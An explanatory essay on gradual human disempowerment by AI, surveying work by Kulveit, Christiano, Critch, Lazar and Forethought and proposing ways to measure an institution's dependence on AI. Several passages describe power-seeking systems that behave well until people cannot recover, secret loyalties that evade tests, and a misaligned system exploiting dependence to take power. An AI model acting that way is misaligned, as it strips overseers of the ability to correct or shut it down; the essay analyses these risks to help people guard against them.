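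The argument depends most on the second claim, which is close to Emerson's rule applied to a whole society. People have power over an employer that needs workers and a government that needs taxpayers, even if they never strike or refuse to pay. If AI gives the employer and the government an alternative, that power shrinks even if no law changes. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this implicit pressure on democratic governments may matter even more than elections. They think it is hard to appreciate because no society has ever been without it, which also means that nobody has observed what happens when it disappears.

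### How the economy, culture and the state could drift

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. The economy is therefore largely people making things for other people. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas find it worthwhile to work, and can pay for it because somebody else wants the buyer's work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. AI might eventually do nearly all cognitive work, which would leave people few other tasks to move to.

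Employers would have several reasons to prefer AI to human workers. They can copy an AI system in moments, whereas a person needs years of training, and they don't have to pay it a minimum wage or make social security contributions for it. People may also stop learning a skill because they expect AI to replace it, even before AI can do so. That would make skilled workers scarcer and give employers another reason to automate.

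Culture has a different safeguard: beliefs and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so those that badly harmed a community tended to disappear when the community failed. If AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas among themselves, a harmful idea no longer needs healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see an early hint of this in "Sydney", a volatile, sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other companies' models will now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. But people spread the story because it fascinated them, so it is weak evidence that a culture could continue without them.

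Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who knows this has a reason not to give the order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI companies with today's rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. People in that future state lose power over it because they are no longer useful to it. Mann also linked power to usefulness when he explained how states gained power by becoming useful to people.

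### Why one might not correct another

Kulveit and colleagues accept that the state can restrain the economy and that public opinion can restrain the state, but they see nothing in these corrections that inherently favours people's interests. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence both governments and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing workers could do the same to weaken labour protections.

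Fixing one of these problems can also make another worse. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, the payments would make up for lost wages, but citizens would rely on the government for food and rent, and it would no longer need them for revenue. Regulating AI-made media to protect people from manipulation would give the government more control over what they hear about it. Giving voters more direct power could limit the government, but would also make its decisions depend more on whatever had shaped voters' opinions.

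Finally, companies, governments and individuals all have incentives to adopt AI at the same time. Companies want cheaper labour, governments want an advantage over their rivals, and people want patient companions and quick answers. A society therefore cannot count on one part staying unchanged while it repairs the others.

### Richer, but with less say

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but control a shrinking share of what happens, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet even basic needs.

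Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods a year and people buy 70 of them. Some decades later it produces 1,000 units and people buy 140. Most of the other 860 might go into computing equipment for companies that AI systems run. People have twice as much as before, but their share has fallen from 70% to 14%, so producers have much less reason to care what people want. This is relative disempowerment, and people might not notice it because they are better off.

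Now suppose that those companies also compete with people for land and energy, and that food and heating triple in price. A household whose income has doubled can then afford only two thirds as much food and heating as before. If prices keep rising faster than incomes, the disempowerment becomes absolute, even though the economy is ten times its former size.

Something similar could happen in politics and culture. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to draft laws and explain them. Kulveit and colleagues compare humanity's possible cultural position to that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but who have little cultural influence over the states they live in.

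### Why it would not be enough to align each system

Suppose every AI system did exactly what its user asked. The managers of one company ask theirs to cut costs, and it finds a way to run the company with half the staff. This hardly changes the country's total wages or the taxes its workers pay. If every company does the same, workers lose much of their income, and businesses and governments lose much of their reason to serve them, though no manager asked for that result. A manager who refused would barely change the outcome and might lose customers to cheaper rivals.

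Tests of individual models could easily miss a loss of human influence that builds up across many deployments. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) includes gradual loss of control among six catastrophic risks from AI, but leading developers typically base their assessments on three of the others: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and a sudden loss of control.

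### Three related accounts

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had earlier described, in *What failure looks like* (2019), a slow catastrophe that begins with the difficulty of measuring some goals. Machine learning can try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that score well, so it is very good at reaching goals that are easy to measure but helps less with those that are hard to measure. For instance, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime.

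The benefits agency could have this problem if it told its system to shorten the average wait for a decision. Suppose 90% of claims are simple and take 5 days, while the other 10% are complicated and take 55. The average is 10 days. The system could halve it by rejecting every complicated claim on the fifth day. A manager would soon notice something so crude and choose a better measure. Christiano expects people to keep making such fixes for a while, until the systems become so complicated that people can't work out what to fix without relying on more AI.

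Christiano described what might happen if people failed to make AI do what they intend, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect trouble even if people succeed. The second half of Christiano's post also describes power-seeking systems, which learn to behave well in order to gain influence, then stop cooperating once people can no longer recover from a widespread failure of automation.

Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, focuses on competition. He imagines companies that automate their management and then their engineering. They trade more and more with one another in materials, construction and machinery, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outsiders. For years they sell people cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they do harm. Eventually they use up things that people need and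 machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch tells several versions of the story. Managers lose their jobs first in one and engineers do in another, but the ending stays the same because competition rewards whichever company automates next. Critch compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Correcting or closing a single company might therefore achieve little, so Critch wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as align the systems.

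*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a future in which society breaks down instead of running smoothly without people. Its "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller harms weaken society until some shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In the paper's example, set in 2040, disinformation, surveillance, insecure household devices and mass unemployment have been doing damage for years when a cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust what they hear fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

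Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That is a good reason to think a collapse could be worldwide, but not that it would be permanent, since economies recovered from the pandemic.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, accuses both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely under its own momentum and society has to adapt. Jedlička argues that in their scenarios each change makes the next one worse, and hardly anything counteracts this. Yet people who lose their work or independence often organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in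 the early 1830s. More recently, opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to sabotage training data. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on the use of AI.

Jedlička expects AI to create new political camps, one of people whose livelihoods depend on it and one of people it has harmed. Countries would also take different paths, because the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese government's control over the economy have no close equivalent in the United States. Fear could change the technology's course before advanced AI arrives, a break Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

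The criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk zigzags to allow for local recoveries. Christiano predicted "significant populist pushes for reform", but thought they would be badly aimed and that any country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. In one of Critch's versions, a government could shut down the automated companies only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them, much like the conflict Jedlička describes. But these writers mostly assume that the opposition would lose, and they give little evidence that it would.

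The historical evidence is inconclusive, since Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Much depends on whether the people who resist still have something that others need. The screenwriters could pressure the studios because the studios needed scripts. A strike by people whom AI has already replaced would not interrupt any work. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, when people have lost the least and so have the least reason to resist.

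Jedlička also accepts that people could gradually lose influence for a long time before unrest interrupted the process, and that a failed uprising might strengthen the existing order. So the critique gives good reasons to doubt that people would lose influence smoothly or everywhere at once, but weaker reasons to think they would keep it.

### Could owners and voters stay in charge?

A more serious objection is that people could stay in control even if AI replaces most work. A fully automated company can be as efficient as its rivals and still pay its profits to shareholders, who spend the money as they like. Voters can tax those profits and share them out. Pensioners already do little paid work, yet democratic governments try hard to keep their votes.

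AI could also help people correct the drift. Carl Shulman, commenting on Christiano's post, argued that people who had fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to align later systems better and to undo harms such as manipulation on social media. If they had already lost the power to do this, Shulman expected them to lose nearly all control. He therefore thought that an intermediate period, in which AI mostly served people while they slowly lost influence, was unlikely to last long.

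Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would protect people for long. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who entered the industrial revolution with great wealth but lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners might also be unable to supervise AI systems that made far more decisions than anyone could review. Many people own few shares or none, so they would have to rely on the state.

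The protection would then depend on whether a state that no longer needed its citizens' work would still obey their votes. The example of pensioners doesn't settle this, because their countries still need the work and taxes of other citizens, most of whom expect to draw a pension one day. Rentier states are a worrying precedent, though their outcomes vary. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, but it still taxes its citizens and needs their labour.

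This objection shows that gradual disempowerment is not inevitable. People who control aligned AI could use it to protect their position. But they would have to agree that something was wrong and act while they still could, and some of the companies best placed to act would be making money from the changes that others wanted to reverse. Shulman's argument is therefore stronger for harms that nearly everyone recognises than for harms that look like progress.

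### Would slow adoption leave enough time?

Organisations often take years to rebuild their work around a new technology, which may give institutions time to adjust. The benefits agency shows how much speed matters. Its fallback capacity fell to 50% in the third year and 10% in the fifth. If the government noticed in the third year and took another three years to pass a law and put it into effect, the agency would have at most 10% of its capacity left. If the decline had been five times slower, the government would have noticed in year 15 and acted by year 18, when the agency would still have had about 35% of its capacity, with 70 people who could decide claims and teach others.

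Slow adoption helps only if somebody notices the problem and acts on it. Economic growth could hide a loss of influence, as in the example of the economy that grew tenfold. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) suggests that governments also hinder a response by continually moving money and experts from long-term prevention to the latest visible crisis, until they have nobody left who can do the long-term work.

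In Sahoo's computer simulation, institutions pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years if they adopt some common safeguards. These figures come from equations Sahoo chose, not from observations of real governments. The scenario begins after artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks) has arrived, so it does not predict when institutions would reach that point.

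Differences between countries could give people more time, because countries that adopt AI later can learn from the others' mistakes. London held back in a similar way when it kept its many small electricity suppliers, though Londoners paid more for their power. Kulveit and colleagues worry that holding back from AI would put a country at a much greater disadvantage. They think the most powerful economies might end up being those where people have the least influence, which is one reason they regard limits on AI's role as mostly stopgaps.

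### Wages and politics so far

If people were already losing economic influence, it might show in their share of national income. Employees' pay and benefits make up about half of US gross domestic income, a smaller share than they did around 1970.

This does not mean that labour's share has fallen ten percentage points from the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite. Their figure comes from the Penn World Table, an international database that also counts an estimate of what self-employed people earn by working. If a country's total income is 100, of which employees receive 50 and self-employed people earn 10 from their labour, the employee share is 50% and the labour share is 60%.

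The fall in the employee share since about 1970 is real, and it is in the direction Kulveit and colleagues would expect. But much of it came long before today's AI, so the fall alone does not show how much effect AI has had. The employee share also falls when profits rise for other reasons, when unions lose bargaining power, or when industries that employ few people grow faster than the rest. Some recent profits may even come from building data centres, before the AI in them replaces any workers.

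A steady share would not have refuted the hypothesis either. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise as AI takes over the first tasks and collapse only shortly before it can do all of them. If wages can rise or fall on the way to the same result, they are a poor test by themselves. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose more direct measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems.

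AI laws provide some evidence for Jedlička's view that societies push back. The European Union has passed a strict law and China has issued binding rules on generative AI, while the US federal government has relied mostly on voluntary measures. Jedlička also points out that many of the workers now threatened by AI are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the machine-breakers were.

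But Jedlička acknowledges that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. A law on AI also may not keep people in control of companies and ministries. China's rules give its government more say over what people hear, which is one way Kulveit and colleagues expect a correction to move the problem elsewhere. They would expect people to have some political influence at this stage anyway, because employers and governments still need them.

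## Does the power belong to the AI system, its maker or no one?

A law to keep people in control of AI has to assign duties to someone, and it is hard to decide whom when nobody planned the dependence on AI. At the benefits agency, the provider sold a useful product, managers left vacancies unfilled and caseworkers approved the drafts. Five years later, the agency could not operate without the system. The power over claimants might belong to the people who make and use the system, to the system itself, or to nobody, if it comes from the arrangement as a whole.

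### Only agents hold power

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar accepts that social structures, such as networks of roles, incentives and norms, can affect people as much as any ruler. But he prefers to treat power as a relation between agents, and holds that "all power is ultimately exercised by agents". In his view, structures matter because they give some agents power over others. He argues that we can describe how a structure distributes benefits and harms without the word "power", but we have no other word for one agent's hold over another.

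On this view, software often gives power to the people who make it. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Before such programs existed, nobody could influence bail decisions in many American jurisdictions at once without going through legislatures or courts. The head of the company behind COMPAS could do so by choosing one definition of fairness over another.

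An agent does not have to be human, though. Lazar thinks a system that only applies rules somebody wrote may be just a tool. But an AI system very likely has power of its own over people if it can substantially affect them, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. It does not have to be conscious or morally responsible.

The agency's drafting system can certainly affect claimants. It is less clear whether the system could do otherwise. With different instructions, it would have assessed earnings over three months instead of twelve, but a thermostat also behaves differently on another setting, so the condition presumably requires more than that. The system most clearly fails the test on control, because the agency could tell it to use three months and the provider could retrain it. But control may stop being effective if people never use it, and the agency's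 staff won't think of changing the twelve-month rule if they have all forgotten it was a choice.

Lazar's verdicts on current systems differ. *Automatic Authorities* treats ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases of systems that exercise power over their users. But in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) writes that a person's relation with a bot still reduces to relations with the people who design or deploy it. He adds that generative AI may change this, but "we are not there yet". These statements are hard to reconcile if power is a social relation. The second, more cautious one fits the benefits agency better, at least while the agency and the provider can still change what the system does.

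### The system as a fourth actor

According to *The Digital Gorilla*, people in practice treat something as an actor when they have to organise their behaviour around its operations, they treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and they cannot easily bypass it. The paper sets aside whether AI systems have minds or deserve rights. By this test, a bank that freezes an account because its fraud-detection system has flagged a payment is responding to another actor's decision, not merely using a tool.

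The main precedent for treating something non-human as an actor is the corporation. For practical reasons, the law lets companies own property, sign contracts and sue, without assuming that they have minds. Markets influence nearly everybody, but they do not qualify as actors because they have no clear boundaries and make no identifiable decisions that someone could contest.

By the fifth year, the agency's drafting system meets this definition. So would the printed book in the earlier example, which contained the system's draft for every possible claim. Caseworkers would organise their day around the book, treat its entries as decisions and be unable to manage without it, and it has clear boundaries and identifiable outputs. Yet we would naturally say that the power belonged to whoever could issue a new edition. Meeting the definition therefore shows that others rely on a thing, but not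 that it holds power separately from the people behind it.

Unlike a book, an AI system can handle cases that nobody anticipated, and some systems carry out their decisions without human review. These differences affect who holds the power mainly by making the system harder to control, which brings us back to Lazar's condition.

The comparison with corporations has limits too. *The Digital Gorilla* cites a remark credited to Baron Thurlow, that corporations have "neither bodies to be punished nor souls to be condemned". But a corporation has money that a court can take and directors who can change its policy, while an AI system normally has neither. The functional definition is still useful to a regulator, who doesn't have to settle what AI systems are to look for ones that institutions cannot bypass.

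### Power that nobody directs

Markets can constrain governments even though they may not be actors. Lindblom called the way they punish reforms an "automatic punishing recoil". This works without lobbying because businesses in a capitalist system decide how to allocate capital, as Farrell and Newman (2016) explain in *Behind Structural Power Lies Structuring Power*.

Later researchers wanted to know when firms use this position deliberately. Culpepper and Reinke, in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts*, separate where a firm's power comes from and how it works. Structural power comes from a firm's place in the economy, and instrumental power from other resources, such as donations and contacts. Either can work automatically or through a deliberate act:

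| | Works automatically | Needs a deliberate act |
|---|---|---|
| **Structural** | A government drops a tax because it expects firms to invest less | A bank refuses a government's terms because it earns most of its money abroad |
| **Instrumental** | Officials favour banks because they used to work for one or hope to | A bank lobbies ministers or donates to their campaigns |

They tested this on the bank rescues of October 2008. The American and British governments both wanted all their large banks to accept state money in exchange for shares, so that accepting it would not mark a bank as weak. Healthy banks disliked the idea. When the head of Wells Fargo objected, the US Treasury secretary, Hank Paulson, warned him that the bank's regulator would declare it short of capital. Wells Fargo made nearly all its loans in the United States and depended on its regulator's goodwill, so it took the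 money. HSBC, which was just as healthy, earned only about 20% of its profits in Britain. It refused the money and threatened to go to court if the government insisted.

The British government put capital into only the two weakest of its large banks, and by 2012 its paper loss had reached £32 billion. The American government made a profit on its investments. Lobbying cannot easily explain the difference, because American banks had closer ties to their Treasury than British banks had to theirs. The evidence comes from a few banks in one crisis, but Culpepper and Reinke found a similar pattern in Germany, where Deutsche Bank earned only 27% of its income at home and also stayed out of a collective rescue.

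Firms can also benefit by doing nothing. Woll (2016) compared bank rescues across countries and found that the financial industry was most powerful when it took no collective action. Where banks did not organise a joint response, the government had to stabilise the economy itself.

Structural power does not always get business what it wants. In 2018 the Dutch government planned to abolish a dividend tax, a change that would have benefited several multinationals, but the plan collapsed. Babic, Huijzer and colleagues (2022) use this case in *How does business power operate?* to argue that the power of business depends greatly on what policymakers believe about business. They also discuss an objection from the political scientists Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson, who argued that the prospect of firms investing less can rule out some policies but "cannot tell governments what to do", so somebody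 has to use influence deliberately to get a particular policy chosen.

Both points apply to AI. An agency that wrongly believes it cannot replace its system will put up with the provider's terms just as if the belief were true. Fear of a backlog may stop the agency from switching the system off, but the model and its instructions determine whether the drafts use three months or twelve, and people can change both.

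Culpepper (2015), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, recommends treating structural power as a set of mutual dependencies between business and the state. By that reasoning, a government should have more influence over an AI provider that earns most of its revenue in that country than over one that could easily leave the market. But Kalaitzake (2022), in *Structural Power without Structure*, notes that this newer research focuses on individual firms and governments, where older work looked at capitalism as a system. Comparing HSBC with Wells Fargo explains why one bank could refuse, but not why governments need banks so badly. Research on AI could have the same flaw if it looked only at which provider wins a negotiation.

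### How a government can use a network

A government can also use a dependence that private companies created for their own reasons. *Weaponised Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how this happens in networks where a few hubs have far more connections than the other nodes.

If 1,000 banks exchanged payment messages through a separate link between each pair, they would need 499,500 links. Connecting them all to one central service would take 1,000 links and be much cheaper. Each new bank also has a reason to join because the others are already there, and once everyone has joined, a rival has to persuade many banks to move together. Every message then passes through one organisation, though nobody needs to have wanted political power.

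A state with authority over that organisation can use it in two ways. It can collect information that passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or it can limit or penalise an opponent's use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. The United States did both with SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international transfers. According to Lawfare, it used SWIFT data after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to target groups that funded terrorists, and in 2012 it and Europe forced SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks.

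Control of a hub gives a state power only if the state also has domestic institutions that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States could make internet companies hand over information but lacked the institutions to make them cut off other countries. They also exclude from their account markets in which many suppliers sell a commodity and buyers need no shared network.

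*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence in terms of any "actor" that exploits its position in a network, which would include a company. A provider that runs one model for thousands of deployers has such a position. Depending on its contracts and security, it may be able to read their requests, and it can stop answering them. A government with authority over the provider might be able to order it to do either. Deployers that run their own copies of an open-weight model avoid both risks from the developer, but not from a cloud firm whose computers they rent. AI also has several competing providers, so their positions are harder to exploit than that of a service nearly every bank has to use.

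### How dependence helps someone who seeks power

A company or government that exploits dependence usually wants better terms or a change of policy, but a small group might want to take over the state. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) raises the same concern as Kulveit and colleagues, that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who can currently refuse a ruler's orders.

Forethought identifies three risks from such AI. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to them, developers could give a system a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect, and a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves. The first two risks arise only after institutions have deployed AI, often for ordinary reasons. In one scenario, a military under pressure from a rival replaces soldiers with robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which takes priority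 when the two conflict, so the robots sometimes follow illegal orders.

Dependence on an AI system makes it easier to take power. An institution gives the system access to its records, payments or equipment, so whoever later controls the system does not have to break in. The institution then loses staff who could have refused an illegal order or told a journalist about it. Suppose a minister wants the benefits agency to reject claims from supporters of another party, and each person who carries out the order has an independent 2% chance of exposing it. If the order requires 200 caseworkers, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. If five technicians can carry it out by changing the system's instructions, the chance is 0.98⁵, or about 90%.

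This assumes that the remaining caseworkers don't notice. But they are used to approving drafts, and few can still work out a decision from the file. The minister can do more the longer they fail to notice.

Even if someone becomes suspicious, the agency will hesitate to switch the system off. Suppose tampering would make every decision wrong, and officials consider a wrong decision as bad as a long delay. If p is the probability that someone has tampered with the system, leaving it on for a year would produce p × 100,000 wrong decisions on average. Switching it off would delay every claim that caseworkers could not decide by hand. Officials who want to do the least harm should therefore switch it off when:

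p > 1 − fallback capacity

Officials need to be more than 20% sure of tampering in the second year, when fallback capacity is 80%, and more than 90% sure in the fifth, when it is 10%. If they thought a wrong decision twice as bad as a delay, they would still need to be more than 45% sure in the fifth year. The minister therefore doesn't have to hide the tampering perfectly. No one has to threaten the officials either, because they can foresee the backlog, just as Lindblom's politicians foresee unemployment.

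A misaligned AI system that sought power, as the argument described earlier predicts, would gain the same advantages. It would already have access, few people could check its work, and switching it off would harm the people it served. It might also benefit from somebody else's coup. Forethought suggests that coup leaders who unknowingly used a misaligned system could succeed for a while, until the system took power from them. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the report, argues that this would be easy because the leaders would have to trust the AI to seize power and would struggle to use other people to control it.

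Dependence on an AI system helps someone seize power only up to a point. A benefits system does not control soldiers, so anyone planning a coup would need other systems too, and different providers might run them. Forethought's third risk, exclusive access to very capable AI, does not require the rest of society to depend on AI. Forethought's scenarios also involve systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as planning and weapons design. But the steps that make misuse easier and shutdown harder do not require that much capability, and could already apply to a system that only drafts letters if the agency could not send any without it.

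### Evidence that would tell the answers apart

The simplest test of whether people hold the power is to have them use it. The agency could tell the system to assess earnings over three months. If the drafts changed promptly and stayed changed, the agency would have effective control over that rule, even if it had never exercised that control before. Researchers would then need to repeat the test on behaviour that nobody had specified, since people cannot correct something they have not noticed.

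If the drafts did not change, this alone would not show that the system held power in its own right, because a faulty system can also fail to respond to instructions. The evidence would be stronger if the system found new ways to reach the same result when people blocked the old ones, and did so under different operators with different aims. The workarounds Anthropic found in its Claude models show some of this flexibility, but the models mostly used it to finish assigned tasks.

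Researchers could test whether the power comes from the arrangement by comparing agencies with different models and managers. If the agencies' fallback capacity fell at about the same rate, the model and managers would explain little of the dependence. If it fell only at agencies whose provider made records hard to move, the provider's choices would explain more.

More than one answer could be right about the same agency, because the tests measure different things. The provider may be able to change the twelve-month rule overnight but unable to give the agency back its trained caseworkers. In the example, people control what the system decides, but the arrangement keeps the agency from leaving. So far there is little reason to count the system as a separate holder of power, though that would change if people could no longer correct it.

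### Who should answer for it

If people hold the power, they should answer for the parts they control. The provider is responsible for how its model behaves by default, and the agency for adopting the drafts and letting its staff shrink. *Automatic Authorities* adds that people who use power must have the authority to do so and follow fair procedures, as well as achieve good results. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Apple decided how contact-tracing apps on their phones would balance privacy against public health. Lazar argues that this decision belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries, whether or not the companies got the balance right. A fair twelve-month rule could have the same fault if nobody with authority over benefits had approved it.

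Even if the system holds the power, somebody still has to compensate the claimants. A fine on the system would fall on its owner, so the law might as well hold the owner liable from the start. *The Digital Gorilla* acknowledges a "responsibility gap" when systems make decisions that nobody is fully responsible for. Calling the system an actor could help lawmakers notice this gap, but it could also give a company an excuse to blame its product.

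If the power comes from the arrangement, nobody may be to blame for how it arose, but some people are better placed than others to change it. Legislators can fund spare staff, and a ministry can stop cutting the budgets of agencies that keep them. Their responsibility grows once they know about the problem. A minister who learned in the third year that the agency's fallback capacity had fallen to 50%, and did nothing, would share responsibility for the backlog if the system failed in the fifth.

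## How can growing dependence on AI be detected and measured?

A minister can act on an agency's declining ability to work without AI only if somebody has measured it. Most organisations know how much they use AI because providers charge them for it, but usage alone is a poor measure of dependence. The benefits agency used 100,000 drafts in both its first and fifth years with the system, while the share of claims it could have decided without the system fell from 100% to 10%.

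To detect a change like this, an organisation has to find out four things:

1. How much of its work would stop or get worse if the system failed.
2. What else could do that work, including its own staff.
3. How long it would take to put the alternative in place.
4. Who can change the system's outputs or refuse to act on them.

Knowing who can change or refuse an AI system's outputs helps distinguish power from ordinary reliance. An agency may need payroll software to pay its staff, but the software only multiplies hours by wages that people have already agreed on. A system that drafts benefit decisions also settles questions that affect which claimants gain and which lose.

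### What political scientists learned from measuring states

Researchers who study states have faced a similar problem. *State Infrastructural Power*, in which Soifer split Mann's concept into capabilities, reach and effects, offers three ways to measure it, and each has a counterpart for AI:

| | For a state | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | Whether the central government can carry out a census, which gives it the information to control society | Whether a provider could change every draft overnight |
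| **Reach** | How much of the territory its institutions cover | What share of decisions, offices and people the system affects |
| **Effects** | Whether Mexico's government managed to change people's idea of the nation through its schools | Whether different people get benefits when the system changes |

Each of these measures can mislead. *State Infrastructural Power* points out that capabilities differ from resources. A provider may own many chips and still be unable to alter a model that its customers run on their own machines. A figure for reach does not show whether staff follow the system's advice. Effects appear only after dependence has grown, and they may have other causes.

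*Measuring State Capacity in Contemporary Latin America* (Soifer, 2012) develops a way to score state capacity. A state that collects taxes well may police badly, so the single figures scholars had often used to judge overall capacity, such as tax revenue or road density, can mislead. An agency's dependence on AI likewise needs to be measured separately for each task, because the agency may be able to answer its phones without AI but not decide claims.

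Soifer also warns against measuring a state's capacity by the outcomes of its programmes, because other things affect those outcomes. A long queue at the benefits agency could mean that the agency depends on a faulty system, or just that unemployment has risen.

Averages can hide uneven capacity. If a ministry has ten agencies with an average fallback capacity of 82%, all ten might be at 82%, or nine might be at 90% and one at 10%. Soifer therefore records both a state's average capacity and how much that capacity varies from place to place.

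The last problem is how to combine the readings. Soifer argues that to have capacity, a state must provide security, raise revenue and administer basic services. Since it needs all three, Soifer multiplies their scores, as with capabilities, reach and effects. Soifer averages imperfect signs of the same thing, such as violent crime, lynchings and the use of private guards, because they can stand in for one another.

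Structural power also has several necessary conditions, so it makes sense to measure it by multiplying. Suppose every claim at the benefits agency goes through the system. On disputed points, such as the period for assessing earnings, staff leave the system's draft unchanged 60% of the time in the first year and 95% of the time in the fifth. Over the same period, the share of claims the agency could not decide without the system rises from 0% to 90%.

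Year 1: 1 × 0.60 × 0 = 0

Year 5: 1 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.86

Averaging the same readings would give 0.53 and 0.95. The first figure would suggest that the system already had considerable power, even though the agency could have dropped it at once. Multiplying the readings has a weakness too, because middling readings give a low product, and three scores of 0.5 give only 0.125. The product is better for tracking one agency over time than for deciding how much power is too much.

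### Switching the system off on purpose

The 10% figure for the benefits agency's fallback capacity in the fifth year is an estimate from a staff list. Its least reliable part is the count of people who can do the work. Managers may include someone who last decided a claim unaided four years ago, and nobody will notice the mistake while the system is running.

The agency can test the estimate with a switch-off drill, in which it withholds the drafts for one week. Suppose it works 50 weeks a year, so it normally handles 2,000 claims a week. During the drill, its 20 qualified caseworkers should decide 10 claims each, or 200 in total, but they decide only 8 each, or 160. Experts recheck these decisions and find 16 mistakes. The agency has therefore made 144 correct decisions, about 7% of a normal week's work.

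A full drill would make many claimants wait, so the agency might test one office or a small sample of claims. It should choose them at random, because managers would be tempted to give easy claims to their best people. It should also give little notice, or staff will practise beforehand.

Even a well-run drill can give an overly optimistic result. People can work late for a week but not for six months. A drill at one agency also leaves other agencies' systems running. If a provider failed across the country, every agency would try to hire the same temporary caseworkers.

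In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, doctors went back to working without the detection software, as they would in a drill, and Pedersen and colleagues found no clear loss of skill. A clinic can examine about as many patients without the software as with it, so counting examinations would not have revealed whether its doctors had become worse at finding polyps. A drill therefore has to check the quality of the work as well as the quantity.

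### How long would a replacement take?

An organisation can estimate how long it would take to replace an AI system by listing the steps and working out which have to wait for others. Suppose the benefits agency would need four months to choose another supplier, three to connect the new system to its payment and appeals programs, and two to test it. Each step depends on the one before, so the replacement would take nine months.

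Replacing the system with people would take longer. Suppose training takes six months and an experienced caseworker can teach two trainees at a time. If half of the qualified staff teach while the other half decide claims, the number who can work unaided doubles every six months. Starting from 20, the agency would have 160 after eighteen months and its original 200 after two years, if it could recruit fast enough.

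These times matter most when compared with the notice the agency would get. If the provider can end the service at three months' notice and another supplier's system would take nine months to install, the agency would have no system for six months. About 50,000 claims would arrive in that time. Staff could decide at most 5,000 by hand, so about 45,000 people would have to wait.

The estimate usually comes from people who have never carried out the replacement, or from a supplier that wants the contract. A legal duty to plan an exit would not solve this if nobody tried the plan. The agency can test part of it by sending some old claims to a rival's model and timing how long usable drafts take. It cannot test whether the rival would have room for new customers if all of the current provider's customers left at once.

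### Does anybody correct the drafts?

The override rate is the share of an AI system's recommendations that people change or reject. An organisation can calculate it by comparing each recommendation with the final decision. A low rate is hard to interpret because it could mean that the recommendations are good or that staff have stopped reading them.

Suppose two agencies each process 1,000 claims, and an AI drafts the decisions. A panel of experts decides the same claims without seeing the drafts, and comparing the drafts with the panel's decisions shows that 40 were wrong at each agency. Staff at each agency changed 40 drafts, an override rate of 4%.

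| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| **Drafts changed** | 40 | 40 |
| **Wrong drafts corrected** | 36 | 4 |
| **Right drafts made wrong** | 4 | 36 |
| **Wrong decisions sent to claimants** | 8 | 72 |

Staff at Agency A caught 90% of the wrong drafts, while staff at Agency B caught 10% and spoiled so many good drafts that claimants would have been better off without any checking. The share of wrong drafts that people catch is therefore much more informative than the override rate. An agency could measure this share without convening a panel by slipping drafts with deliberate mistakes into the ordinary work, as long as it stopped them before they reached a claimant.

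This measure would still miss the twelve-month rule for assessing earnings. The staff handbook now includes that rule, so a panel that followed the handbook would mark the drafts as correct. To find such rules, the agency needs a record of who decided each one and when. A rule that nobody remembers choosing may have come from the system. The agency can then order a change to that rule and measure how long it takes before the drafts reflect it.

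### Five vendors, three models

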